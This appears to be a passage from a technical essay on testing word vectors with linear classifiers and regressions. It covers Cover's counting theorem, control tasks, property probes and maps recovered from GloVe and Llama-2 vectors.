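A training objective can produce a pattern that isn't written into it. For example, a map drawn using only a table of distances between towns will show the towns along a straight road in a line. Skip-gram trains vectors so that their dot products match co-occurrence. If going from *king* to *queen* changes how often each context word appears nearby by the same factors as going from *man* to *woman*, the vectors that match best have parallel gender offsets. Ri (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, found that a simpler objective, which only pulls some pairs of words together and pushes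 others apart, was enough to create the parallel structure. Training was up to 50 times as fast as with popular methods.

Schluter's objection does rule out a weaker argument, that word vectors must have parallel offsets because training succeeded. In a text where gender affected which words appear near terms for royals and near terms for commoners in unrelated ways, skip-gram could reach an equally good value of its objective, but king − queen would not be parallel to man − woman. Each relation has to be checked separately to see whether a real text has this problem.

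## Testing categories with a classifier on single words

A linear classifier directly tests whether a flat boundary separates a category from all other words. This test uses single words, whereas parallel offsets involve pairs of words. The classifier computes a weighted sum of a word's coordinates, adds a constant called the intercept, and puts the word in the category if the result is above zero.

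PaulHoule, the Hacker News user who objected to plots of 20 words, tried this test with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. He trained classifiers for gendered words, parts of speech and colour words. They usually seemed to work up to about 20 examples, but with more, "performance fell apart". He wrote that he had never seen this result published, because researchers who get it assume they made a mistake.

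This is an anecdote, without accuracy figures, word lists or code. PaulHoule also didn't say whether he scored the classifiers on their training words or on new ones, which matters because the two scores normally move in opposite directions as the training list grows.

### Why 20 words prove nothing

A list of p words can be divided into members and non-members in 2ᵖ ways. Cover (1965) worked out how many of these labellings a flat boundary can separate without error. The answer is the same for any points in general position, which here means that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. If the points have N coordinates and the boundary passes through the origin, the number is

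C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

An intercept has the same effect as one extra coordinate that equals 1 for every word, so N is 51 for vectors of 50 numbers.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points gives at least one labelling of the enlarged set. It gives two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(p, N−1) of the labellings. Hence

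C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1).

For example, *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* form a rectangle in the plane, so N is 3 (two coordinates and an intercept). A straight line can separate all 8 labellings of *man*, *woman* and *king*. In 6 of them, the line can also pass through *queen*, so *queen* can take either label. This gives 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings of the four words, out of 16. The two that a line cannot separate give *man* and *queen* one label and *woman* and *king* the other.

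For vectors of 50 numbers, the formula gives these shares:

| Words | Share of all labellings that a flat boundary can separate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 51 | 100% |
| 80 | 99% |
| 102 | 50% |
| 120 | 5% |
| 200 | less than one in a trillion |

A classifier can fit twenty words as easily as a map can. With 300 numbers per word, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 301 words and half of the possible labellings of 602 words.

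Cover also studied whether the training words determine the label of a new word. The new word is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training words put it in the category and others leave it out. From Orhan's recursion, the share of separable labellings that leave the new word ambiguous is C(p, N−1) / C(p, N). With 50-number vectors, this share is 100% for 20 training words, so a perfect fit to them doesn't determine the label of any other word. The share falls to 84% for 102 training words and 33% for 200.

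### Why training accuracy falls when the vectors hold real information

Random labels make the fall in training accuracy easy to understand, but it also happens when the category is real. Suppose that the 50 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average member lies 2.07 units from the average non-member. The groups overlap, so even the best possible boundary gets only 85% of words right. Now take the simplest linear classifier, which puts its boundary halfway between the two averages in the training words. Its approximate accuracy is:

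| Training words | Real category, training words | Real category, new words | Random vectors, training words | Random vectors, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 71% | 93% | 50% |
| 100 | 89% | 80% | 76% | 50% |
| 500 | 86% | 84% | 62% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 85% | 54% | 50% |

As training words are added, the classifier's accuracy on them falls from 96% to 85%, even though it gets better at recognising new members of the category. With 20 training words, training accuracy hardly distinguishes a real category (96%) from random vectors (93%). Accuracy on new words is the better measure to plot because it distinguishes the two even at that size.

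If PaulHoule scored his classifiers on their training words, he may have seen the decline in accuracy that even a working classifier shows as its training list grows. If he used new words, something else went wrong. One possible cause is that longer lists bring in rarer and more ambiguous words. Another is that a least-squares classifier with no restraint on its weights can get worse on new words as the number of training words approaches the number of coordinates, and then recover as more are added. With 50 coordinates, that decline could start soon after 20 words. PaulHoule attributed the early success to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Cover's formula supports that explanation, but not his further conclusion that a classifier for words can't work.

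### Choosing the words

The researcher should take the list of category members from a dictionary or a published database and fix it before training anything. For colour words, this means deciding whether *navy*, *rose* and *orange* count.

The non-members need to be chosen as carefully as the members, because they determine what the classifier has to tell apart. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, predicted that word vectors would not reveal whether a thing is made of wood, since texts seldom mention it. Their classifier did well anyway. They suspect this is because many of the non-wooden things on their list were animals and foods, so the classifier only had to tell those from furniture and similar objects. A better list would have included metal chairs and plastic spoons.

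Members and non-members should also match in part of speech and frequency. If the colour words are common adjectives and the other words are rare nouns, the classifier may have learned nothing about colour. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to predict whether a noun has one broad meaning or several. On a data set where guessing gets 50%, a linear classifier on the vectors got 72.3%, and one given only the word's frequency got 67.3%. The gap was wider on their main data set, at 77.9% against 64.8%. A frequency-only classifier is easy to add to any test of this kind.

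The length of a vector can also carry information. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues scaled all vectors to length 1, the 72.3% fell to 70.1%. *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2023) tested skip-gram and GloVe vectors for the relation between a broader term and a narrower one, such as *animal* and *dog*. Both kinds contained some information about this relation, but only vectors trained on taxonomic data had any of it in their lengths. Running the classifier with and without scaling shows whether length matters for a particular category.

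### Splitting, fitting and scoring

The test words must be new to the classifier, and a random split doesn't quite ensure this. If *dog* is in the training set and *dogs* is in the test set, the classifier can get *dogs* right just because the two vectors are close. Linzen's baseline found the plural of a noun by closeness alone 70% of the time. Sommerauer and Fokkens tested on each word in turn after training on all the others. Their list of things that kill included both *dengue* and *dengue virus*, so each was in the training set when the other was tested. It's safer to group inflections, compounds and near-synonyms, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set.

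Regularisation keeps the classifier from relying on accidents of the training list. The usual form adds a penalty for large squared weights. The researcher should choose its strength by splitting the training words again, without touching the test words. After that, the learning curve takes little work:

1. Set aside 200 test words, half of them members.
2. Train on 20 of the remaining words, then on 50, 100, 200, 500 and so on, keeping members and non-members equal.
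3. Repeat each size with many different random draws, and plot the average accuracy on the training words and on the test words.
4. Run everything again with random vectors, and again with the true vectors but shuffled labels.

In both controls, accuracy on the test words should stay near 50%. If it doesn't, the split or the scoring has a mistake. Accuracy on the training words in the controls shows how much the classifier can memorise at each size, and the real curve should be compared with it.

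Small categories are hard to test. English doesn't have 500 common colour words, so with 300-number vectors the classifier can always fit its training list perfectly. Shorter vectors and stronger regularisation help, but the result will remain uncertain.

The test set also needs to be large enough. The 95% interval for an accuracy a on n words is roughly a ± 1.96 √(a(1 − a)/n). With 200 balanced test words, this is ±7 points at 50% accuracy and ±5 points at 85%. With 20 test words, it is ±22 points at 50%, and a score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%. These figures assume that the words are independent, so groups of related words make the real interval wider.

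Researchers can run the test on both the 2014 GloVe vectors and the 2024 ones from Carlson and colleagues to see whether a result depends on one collection of texts.

### Control tasks

Control tasks are a well-known variant of shuffled labels for data in which the same word appears many times. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained classifiers to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The vectors came from ELMo, an early language model that computes a new vector for a word in each sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it that tag wherever it appeared. A classifier can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random tags selectivity.

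| Classifier | Accuracy, true tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four classifiers are almost equally good at the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units also memorises nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3% is therefore weaker evidence about the vectors than the linear classifier's 97.2%. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large weights could both raise selectivity. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, switches off random coordinates during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

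The control task is less useful for single static vectors than its reputation suggests. As Hewitt and Liang note, a classifier can beat chance on the control task's random tags only for words it saw in training. If the data is split by word, so that the training and test sets share no words, the control task is the same as the shuffled-label control, and accuracy on the test words is at chance.

A control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag, becomes essential when a researcher tests static vectors on running text, where most test words also occur in the training sentences. Even poor vectors can then do well if they are distinctive, because the classifier can look up each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear classifier reached 96.3% accuracy with an untrained network on top of ELMo's fixed word vectors, and 96.6% with ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity, which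 is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the random tags. In real text *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is to memorise the tag of every word seen in training and guess the most frequent tag for the others, which makes the task unlike any in real language. The objection is weaker for static vectors, because *love* has the same vector in both uses.

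Another approach replaces accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label with two equally likely values takes 1 bit, but only 0.15 bits if the classifier gives the right value a probability of 0.9. In one version, the sender trains the classifier on the labels sent so far before sending the next batch. The total number of bits summarizes the learning curve, and is smaller when the classifier learns quickly from the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies the method to Hewitt and Liang's data and reports that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't need careful tuning of the classifier's size.

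Researchers now mostly use these controls on language models. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method for part-of-speech tags, giving each distinct word a random tag and relabelling the training, validation and test sets to match.

### Classifiers for properties of things

Classifiers for single words had already been published, contrary to PaulHoule's claim. Hewitt and Liang cite work from 2015 that used linear classifiers to extract part of speech, gender, tense and number from Word2Vec and GloVe vectors. *What's in an Embedding?* (Köhn, 2015), one of the papers they cite, compared several kinds of vectors across a variety of languages, though it tested grammatical gender, not the difference between "king" and "queen". ConceptNet's popular tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* trains a classifier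 to recognise positive and negative words, and the classifier also picks up prejudices that are not in the labels.

Published results are much better for some kinds of category than for others. *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues, 2015) compared taxonomic properties of concrete nouns, such as being an animal, with attributes such as colour and size. The scores are F1, which combines the share of true members that the classifier finds with the share of the words it picks that are true members. The four kinds of vectors tested had average scores of up to 0.73 on taxonomic properties but no more than 0.37 on attributes.

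Sommerauer and Fokkens looked for the reason. They guessed that vectors would capture properties that affect how a thing interacts with the world, since these affect what people write about it, and would miss properties such as colour that make little difference. They made predictions for 11 properties and tested them on the 300-dimensional Google News vectors. The words came from a database in which people had listed the properties of 638 things. Because people may leave out true properties (the entry for *falcon* included that it is a bird but not that it is an animal), Sommerauer and Fokkens checked the words not listed as having a property by hand or asked crowd workers.

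F1 is hard to judge by itself, because a classifier that labels every word a member scores well when most of the words are members. The table shows that baseline score, calculated from the word counts, next to the results. For the properties marked "crowd", the words come only from crowd workers' judgements, which gave a better mix of non-members.

| Property | Members / non-members | F1 if every word is labelled a member | F1, nearest neighbours | F1, linear classifier |
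|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Found in seas (crowd) | 47 / 28 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dangerous (crowd) | 131 / 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Kills (crowd) | 67 / 49 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
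| Yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The linear classifier beats the trivial answer for every property, but by only about 0.1 for *dangerous* and *kills*, and by less than that for *red* and *yellow*. The result for *has wheels* is the most convincing success, because few of the words are members and many of the non-members are also vehicles. The classifiers correctly labelled *unicycle* and *limousine* as having wheels, and *sled* and *skidoo* as not having them. They also labelled *rhinoceros* as dangerous, but not *giraffe* or *zebra*. The high scores for *black* and *made of wood* contradict the predictions, but the badly chosen non-members probably explain both.

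Sommerauer and Fokkens take the gap between the classifier and the nearest-neighbour method as a sign that the vectors hold a property beyond general similarity. The comparison is unfair to the nearest-neighbour method, which accepted a word only if it was among the 100 to 1,000 words closest to the members' average. No property had more than 428 words, so the search must have covered a much larger vocabulary, where other words can rank above true members. This would explain why the method scored 0.29 for cooking, far below the 0.82 for answering "yes" every time. A classifier that uses only similarity to the average would be a better comparison, as Sommerauer and Fokkens suggest for future work.

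Sommerauer and Fokkens trained their classifiers on between 74 and 427 words, and for most properties the classifiers still recognised words they hadn't seen, which contradicts PaulHoule's results. They mostly failed on colours, which fits PaulHoule's results, but Sommerauer and Fokkens asked whether a *banana* is yellow, while PaulHoule seems to have asked whether *yellow* is a colour. PaulHoule's question should be much easier to learn from the surrounding words.

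### A test with 44,250 training words

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues ran a test with too many words for memorisation to explain the results. They used Wikipedia articles to assign the nouns and names that link to them to one or more of 34 classes, such as person, location, food, disease and colour. They trained skip-gram vectors on 550 million words of Wikipedia text. For each class, they then trained a separate classifier on 44,250 words and tested it on another 44,250.

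With 300 numbers per word, the linear classifiers had an F1 of 0.745, pooled over all the classes. Assigning classes at random in proportion to their frequency scored 0.273. Always naming the most common classes could score higher without using the word vectors, but given the 0.273 and the average of 1.75 classes per word, no fixed answer for all words could score above about 0.52. There were 147 training words for each of a linear classifier's 301 adjustable numbers, and the score is for words outside the training set. PaulHoule's collapse after 20 examples is therefore not a general property of word vectors.

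Classifiers with a hidden layer scored higher, at 0.787. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude that the classes are not linearly separable and that linear classifiers are "insufficient for semantic probing". The first conclusion is right if it means that the classes cannot be separated perfectly. The second is too strong, because linear classifiers could recover most of the information that those with a hidden layer did. On a subset of 13,000 training words that also appear in the published vocabularies, linear classifiers scored 0.667 with the 2014 GloVe vectors, and classifiers with a hidden layer scored 0.685.

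The design leaves some doubts. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues built the dataset so that half of the words belong to more than one class, a much larger share than in the full vocabulary, which makes the task harder. On the other hand, they split the words at random, without keeping related names together, and didn't match the classes for frequency. The pooled score also doesn't show how well the classifiers did on a rare class such as colour.

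### Words with several senses

PaulHoule also complained that each word gets only one vector. The two meanings of *bat*, the mammal and the sports equipment, share a vector, so a search for one also brings up words related to the other.

A linear classifier makes it easy to see what this costs. Suppose that the vector of an ambiguous word is the average of one vector for each sense, weighted by how often each sense occurs. The classifier's score for the word is then the same weighted average of its scores for the senses. Let the animal classifier give the mammal a score of 2 and the sports equipment −1. If the mammal makes up a share s of all occurrences, *bat* scores

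2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1,

which is above zero only if s is more than a third. In a text full of baseball, the classifier will say that a bat is not an animal, and the test will count this as an error.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in real vectors. Their classifiers recognised common senses well, but success dropped sharply once a class accounted for less than 30% of a word's occurrences. For words with more than three classes, the classifiers identified 60% to 70% of the classes.

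The researchers then tested whether the errors come from giving each word a single vector or from how that vector weights the word's senses. They trained a separate vector for each class of a word, such as *apple* the food and *Apple* the company, and then combined these into one vector. The linear classifiers scored 0.800 when every class had equal weight and 0.699 when classes were weighted by frequency, compared with 0.745 for ordinary skip-gram vectors. One vector can therefore hold several senses, and much of the loss comes from common senses outweighing rare ones.

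Sommerauer and Fokkens found a harder case in words for animals that people eat, such as *chicken*, *rabbit* and *turkey*. They trained one classifier for animals and one for food on 243 words with a single sense, then tested both on 57 words that included the ambiguous ones. The classifiers recognised only a word's dominant sense, with the animal classifier scoring an F1 of 0.88 and the food classifier 0.36. Labelling every word as a member of the category would have scored 0.79 on either test.

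Leaving ambiguous words out of the test overstates how well the vectors work for ordinary text, but including them lowers the score even if the boundary between the categories is sound. It's best to report accuracy both for the whole list and for the words whose labelled sense is the usual one in the training text.

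## Testing graded properties: size, place and date

A graded property, such as an animal's size or the year a person died, has a value instead of a yes-or-no label. Researchers can find a direction for it in the vectors by subtracting the vector for one word from that of its opposite, such as *small* from *large*, or by fitting a regression to known values. The two methods need different tests because only the regression uses known values to find the direction.

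### Opposites and ridge regression

The first method draws a line from one opposite to the other, d = large − small, and projects each word onto it. The score of a word with vector x is

x·d / |d|.

This needs no labelled data. Human ratings come in only afterwards, to check the scores.

Ridge regression starts from words whose values are known. It chooses the weights w and an intercept b that minimise

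Σ (y − w·x − b)² + λ|w|²,

where y is a word's known value and λ sets the penalty for large weights. If X is the table of word vectors and y the list of values, both with their averages subtracted, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix.

In an invented example with two numbers per word, let *small* be (0, 1), *large* (3, 5), *mouse* (1, 0), *dog* (1, 2) and *horse* (3, 2). The line d from *small* to *large* is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *mouse* scores 0.6, *dog* 2.2 and *horse* 3.4. These scores put the animals in the right order of size, but they have no unit.

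Suppose people rate the three animals 1, 3 and 5 for size. With λ = 0, the regression gives weights of (1, 1) and an intercept of 0, which reproduce the ratings exactly. With λ = 4, the weights shrink to (0.5, 0.5), the intercept becomes 1.5, and the predictions are 2, 3 and 4. But with λ = 0, the regression also fits the nonsensical ratings 5, 1 and 3 exactly, with weights of (1, −2) and an intercept of 4. The projection orders the animals the same way whatever the ratings are.

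Like a linear classifier, a regression can fit a short list of words perfectly, so only its score on held-out words is meaningful. A projection can be scored on every word if the researcher chose the opposites before seeing any results, because trying ten sets of opposites and reporting the best one also fits the direction to the ratings.

### Projecting things onto scales

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of projection in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*. They used nine categories, most with 50 words: animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, world cities, US states and first names. They matched these with 17 features, such as size, danger and wealth, to make 52 combinations that people could sensibly rate. For each combination, 25 people rated every word on a sliding scale.

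Each end of a scale had three words, such as *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* at one end of the danger scale and *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* at the other. The scale's direction was the average of the nine vector differences between words at opposite ends. The median correlation between projections and ratings was 0.47 for GloVe, 0.41 for fastText (a later method related to Word2Vec) and 0.33 for Word2Vec. With GloVe, 32 of the 52 combinations did significantly better than shuffled labels on both this correlation and the share of pairs in the right order.

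| Feature | Correlation between GloVe projections and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.70 to 0.94 in all six categories tested |
| Danger | 0.38 to 0.79 in all six categories tested |
| Wetness | animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Intelligence | names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
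| Indoors or outdoors | sports 0.65, clothing 0.32, professions −0.13 |
| Speed | animals 0.36, sports 0.03 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |
| Loudness | animals −0.08 |
| Cost | states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

Disagreement among the raters doesn't explain most of the failures. When Grand and colleagues split the raters of each combination into two halves, the median correlation between the halves was 0.94. The successes also don't depend on a few obvious cases such as whales and mice. When Grand and colleagues left out the ten words with the most extreme ratings, the median correlation for the 32 successful combinations fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but agreement among the raters fell too.

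The gap between size (0.67) and weight (0.07) for animals is odd because big animals tend to be heavy, so vectors that can order animals by size contain most of what is needed to order them by weight. The problem is more likely the scale, since words for weight, such as *light*, have other common meanings. A failed projection is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack information about weight.

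Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tested this by fitting directions to the human ratings, with and without the opposites. Directions that used both predicted held-out ratings markedly better than opposites alone, especially where the opposites had worked badly. The fitted directions corrected scales that placed *bee* and *ant* too high for size, and *tights* and *stockings* too high for looking expensive. With about 50 rated words per category, a held-out fifth is only about ten words, which gives 45 pairs to put in order. Erk and Apidianaki therefore also compared each held-out word with every training word, which adds 400 pairs.

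Two results from Grand and colleagues are weaker than they look. They report that each of the nine lines for a feature has an average cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.10 for lines from another feature. But each line shares a word with four of the other eight. Even six unrelated words, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, would give a cosine of 4/√88, or 0.43. So the nine lines agree only slightly more than shared words alone would produce.

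The best result, gender for first names, may also come more from separating groups than from grading names within them. The list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones. If the ratings keep these groups apart, an ordering based only on the groups gets all 800 pairs of names from different groups right, plus half of the other 425 by chance, or 83% overall. GloVe got 87%. A correlation of 0.94 can therefore come mostly from differences between the groups, with little correct ordering within them. Place and date raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

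### Maps from text

Projection onto opposites also works for places, though not very well. In *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022) scored 25 European capitals by subtracting the cosine similarity of each city's vector to *South* from its similarity to *North*. They did the same with *East* and *West*. Across eight languages, latitude accounted for 24% of the variance in the north-south score, and longitude for 10% of the variance in the east-west score. Earlier studies that built maps from text had recovered only the cities' positions relative to one another, so their methods couldn't distinguish a map from its mirror image.

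Researchers used regression to predict facts about places from word vectors before the current interest in language models. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015), Gupta, Boleda and colleagues predicted numerical and categorical facts about countries and cities with 30% less error than a baseline. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three language models, including GPT-2, were no better than Word2Vec at predicting the coordinates of cities.

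Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, objected that such studies used only small models and a few hundred cities. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures, and fitted ridge regressions to the vectors that Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, computes while processing each name. The regressions performed well enough for them to conclude that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

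In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) ran the same regressions on static vectors, which the earlier researchers had not done. Barenholtz used the same names and the same training and test split, represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, and chose the ridge penalty without using the test items. The paper's other two experiments, on pain and emotion, involve classifying whole texts.

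The measure is R², the share of variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse. For coordinates, R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For the year of death it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 and 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model they tested.

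Part of this gap comes from names that don't identify anyone by themselves. An average of word vectors can't tell two people called John Smith apart. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On that easier subset, the results were:

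| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
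| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

With one vector per article, static vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B on dates. On places, they match Pythia-2.8B in R², but their median error is twice as large as Pythia's. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so the article vectors must make fewer very large errors than Pythia-2.8B and many more moderate ones. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because each is already tied to a particular person or place, while a language model has to identify that person or place from the name.

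### What the regression picks up

Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to a place name changes with the place's position. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, western ones to American universities such as *ucla* and *purdue*, and southern ones to *mozambican* and *dengue*. Some of the correlations reach 0.45, even though none of these words gives a coordinate. Removing the directions spanned by country names lowered GloVe's R² for latitude by 0.095, about three times as much as removing the directions spanned by comparable random words. Removing words for the points of the compass lowered it no more than removing random words did. The regression therefore relies mostly on regional vocabulary, and hardly at all on the *North* and *South* that Gatti and colleagues used.

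Regional vocabulary can show which part of the world a place is in without showing where in that part it is. Gurnee and Tegmark had already pointed out that if vectors record only a place's country, a regression can still produce a good map by giving each country a weight equal to its latitude. The geography would then come from the training labels. The same can happen with groups much larger than countries.

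Given each place's correct country, predicting the average position of the training places in that country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. So a high R² requires almost no information about where places lie within a country. To measure that information separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and true positions, then correlated the differences.

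| Vectors | Correlation within continents, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

GloVe's predictions are nearly useless for telling the north of a country from the south. Within a continent, they contain some information about latitude and less about longitude.

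However, these figures probably understate the information in the vectors. Nearly all the variance lies between countries, so a regression on world coordinates gains almost nothing by fitting the differences within them. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's vectors everything that a country label could predict and fitted a new regression to the rest, the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. Then removing what the leftover part of GloVe could predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size barely changed them. GloVe must therefore share some of this structure within countries. A regression fitted directly to GloVe's vectors and positions within countries would show how much.

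For dates, the corresponding comparison within centuries is less informative than one using broad eras. GloVe's correlation within centuries is 0.05, but its typical error is 175 years, so it shouldn't be expected to order people who died in the same century. Knowing the century of death gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, because a century is itself a rounded date. Knowing only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or later still gives an R² of 0.80, compared with GloVe's 0.50. After Barenholtz subtracted each era's average vector from GloVe, the remainder explained only 4% of the variance, so GloVe's timeline is mostly a rough division into eras.

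### When the test group is new

A random split puts some French places in the training set and others in the test set, so it tests whether the regression can handle new items from familiar groups. Barenholtz tested whether the direction extends to unfamiliar groups by holding out each of five continents in turn and fitting the regression to the other four. For the historical figures, Barenholtz divided them by year of death into five blocks of equal size and held out each block in turn.

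| Vectors | Latitude, random split / continent held out | Longitude, random split / continent held out | Year of death, random split / period held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / −0.52 | 0.55 / −0.89 | 0.50 / −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 / −0.40 | 0.60 / −0.94 | 0.43 / −0.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / −0.31 | 0.79 / −0.74 | 0.68 / 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / −0.22 | 0.89 / −0.64 | 0.78 / 0.19 |

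When a whole continent is held out of the regression's training data, predictions from word vectors are worse than guessing the average position, and so are predictions from language models. With the Americas held out, GloVe's median error in longitude was 142 degrees. The regression had learned which vocabulary goes with the regions in its training data, which didn't help it locate a new region.

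The average is a hard baseline to beat here, because it includes the held-out group. A person who had never seen that group could only guess the average of the other four. With five equal blocks, leaving one out moves the average away from it, so that its distance from the guess grows by a factor of 5/4 and the squared distance by 25/16. If the blocks account for 80% of the variance in death years, as the three eras do, guessing the training average gives

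R² = 1 − (0.8 × 25/16 + 0.2) = −0.45.

GloVe's −0.11 and Word2Vec's −0.16 are clearly better than that, so their directions for date extend a little into unseen periods. Longitude still fails after the same allowance. Based on rough average positions for the continents, guessing the training average would score about −0.7, which is better than either set of word vectors.

The size of the missing group also matters. Gurnee and Tegmark held out single countries while leaving their neighbours in the training set. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true position than its own prediction did. Random guessing would give 50%. For Llama-2-7B, holding out a country raised this share from 7% to 17%, and the held-out countries tended to land in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Holding out single centuries made almost no difference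 (12.9% and 13.3%), since people who died in the centuries before and after were still in the training set. A regression can often fill a gap in a map or timeline even if it can't predict positions beyond the edge.

Theory gives a reason to expect this. Karkada and colleagues, whose work on co-occurrence explained the circle of months, found that words for years lie on a smooth curve with ripples. Each main component of the vectors rises and falls in a wave as the years pass. A regression can still estimate the year from a weighted sum of several waves, and each added wave makes the estimate more precise. But weights that fit one part of the curve may not fit another. For example, suppose that dates run from −1 to 1 and that a word's only coordinate is sin(90° × date). At dates of −⅓ and ⅓ the coordinate is −0.5 and 0.5, so a line fitted to that middle stretch multiplies the coordinate by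 ⅔. At a date of 1, the coordinate is 1 and the line predicts 0.67, which is a third too low even though the vectors contain no noise.

### Choosing the split

The split between training and test data should match the claim being tested. A random split is the right test for filling in missing coordinates for towns in countries already in the dataset. Testing whether latitude has a direction in the vectors requires a grouped split, first with single countries held out and then with whole continents. Researchers should compare each result with a baseline that always predicts the training average, and report the correlation within groups alongside the overall R².

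Names that share words need extra care even in a random split. If many training places in Latin America have *San* in their names, a regression can locate a new *San* by using the memorized location of that word. Control tasks expose this kind of lookup. The effect may be large, since Barenholtz found that Llama-2-7B's fixed vector for the last word or word-piece of a name, before the model has done any processing, gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, about the same as GloVe.

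The random-vector control can measure how much of the R² comes from memorizing words that recur in names. It averages random word vectors over each name, so any R² it achieves must come from those recurring words. Only the additional R² achieved with the trained vectors reflects information from co-occurrence.

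## What a document classifier can reveal about word vectors

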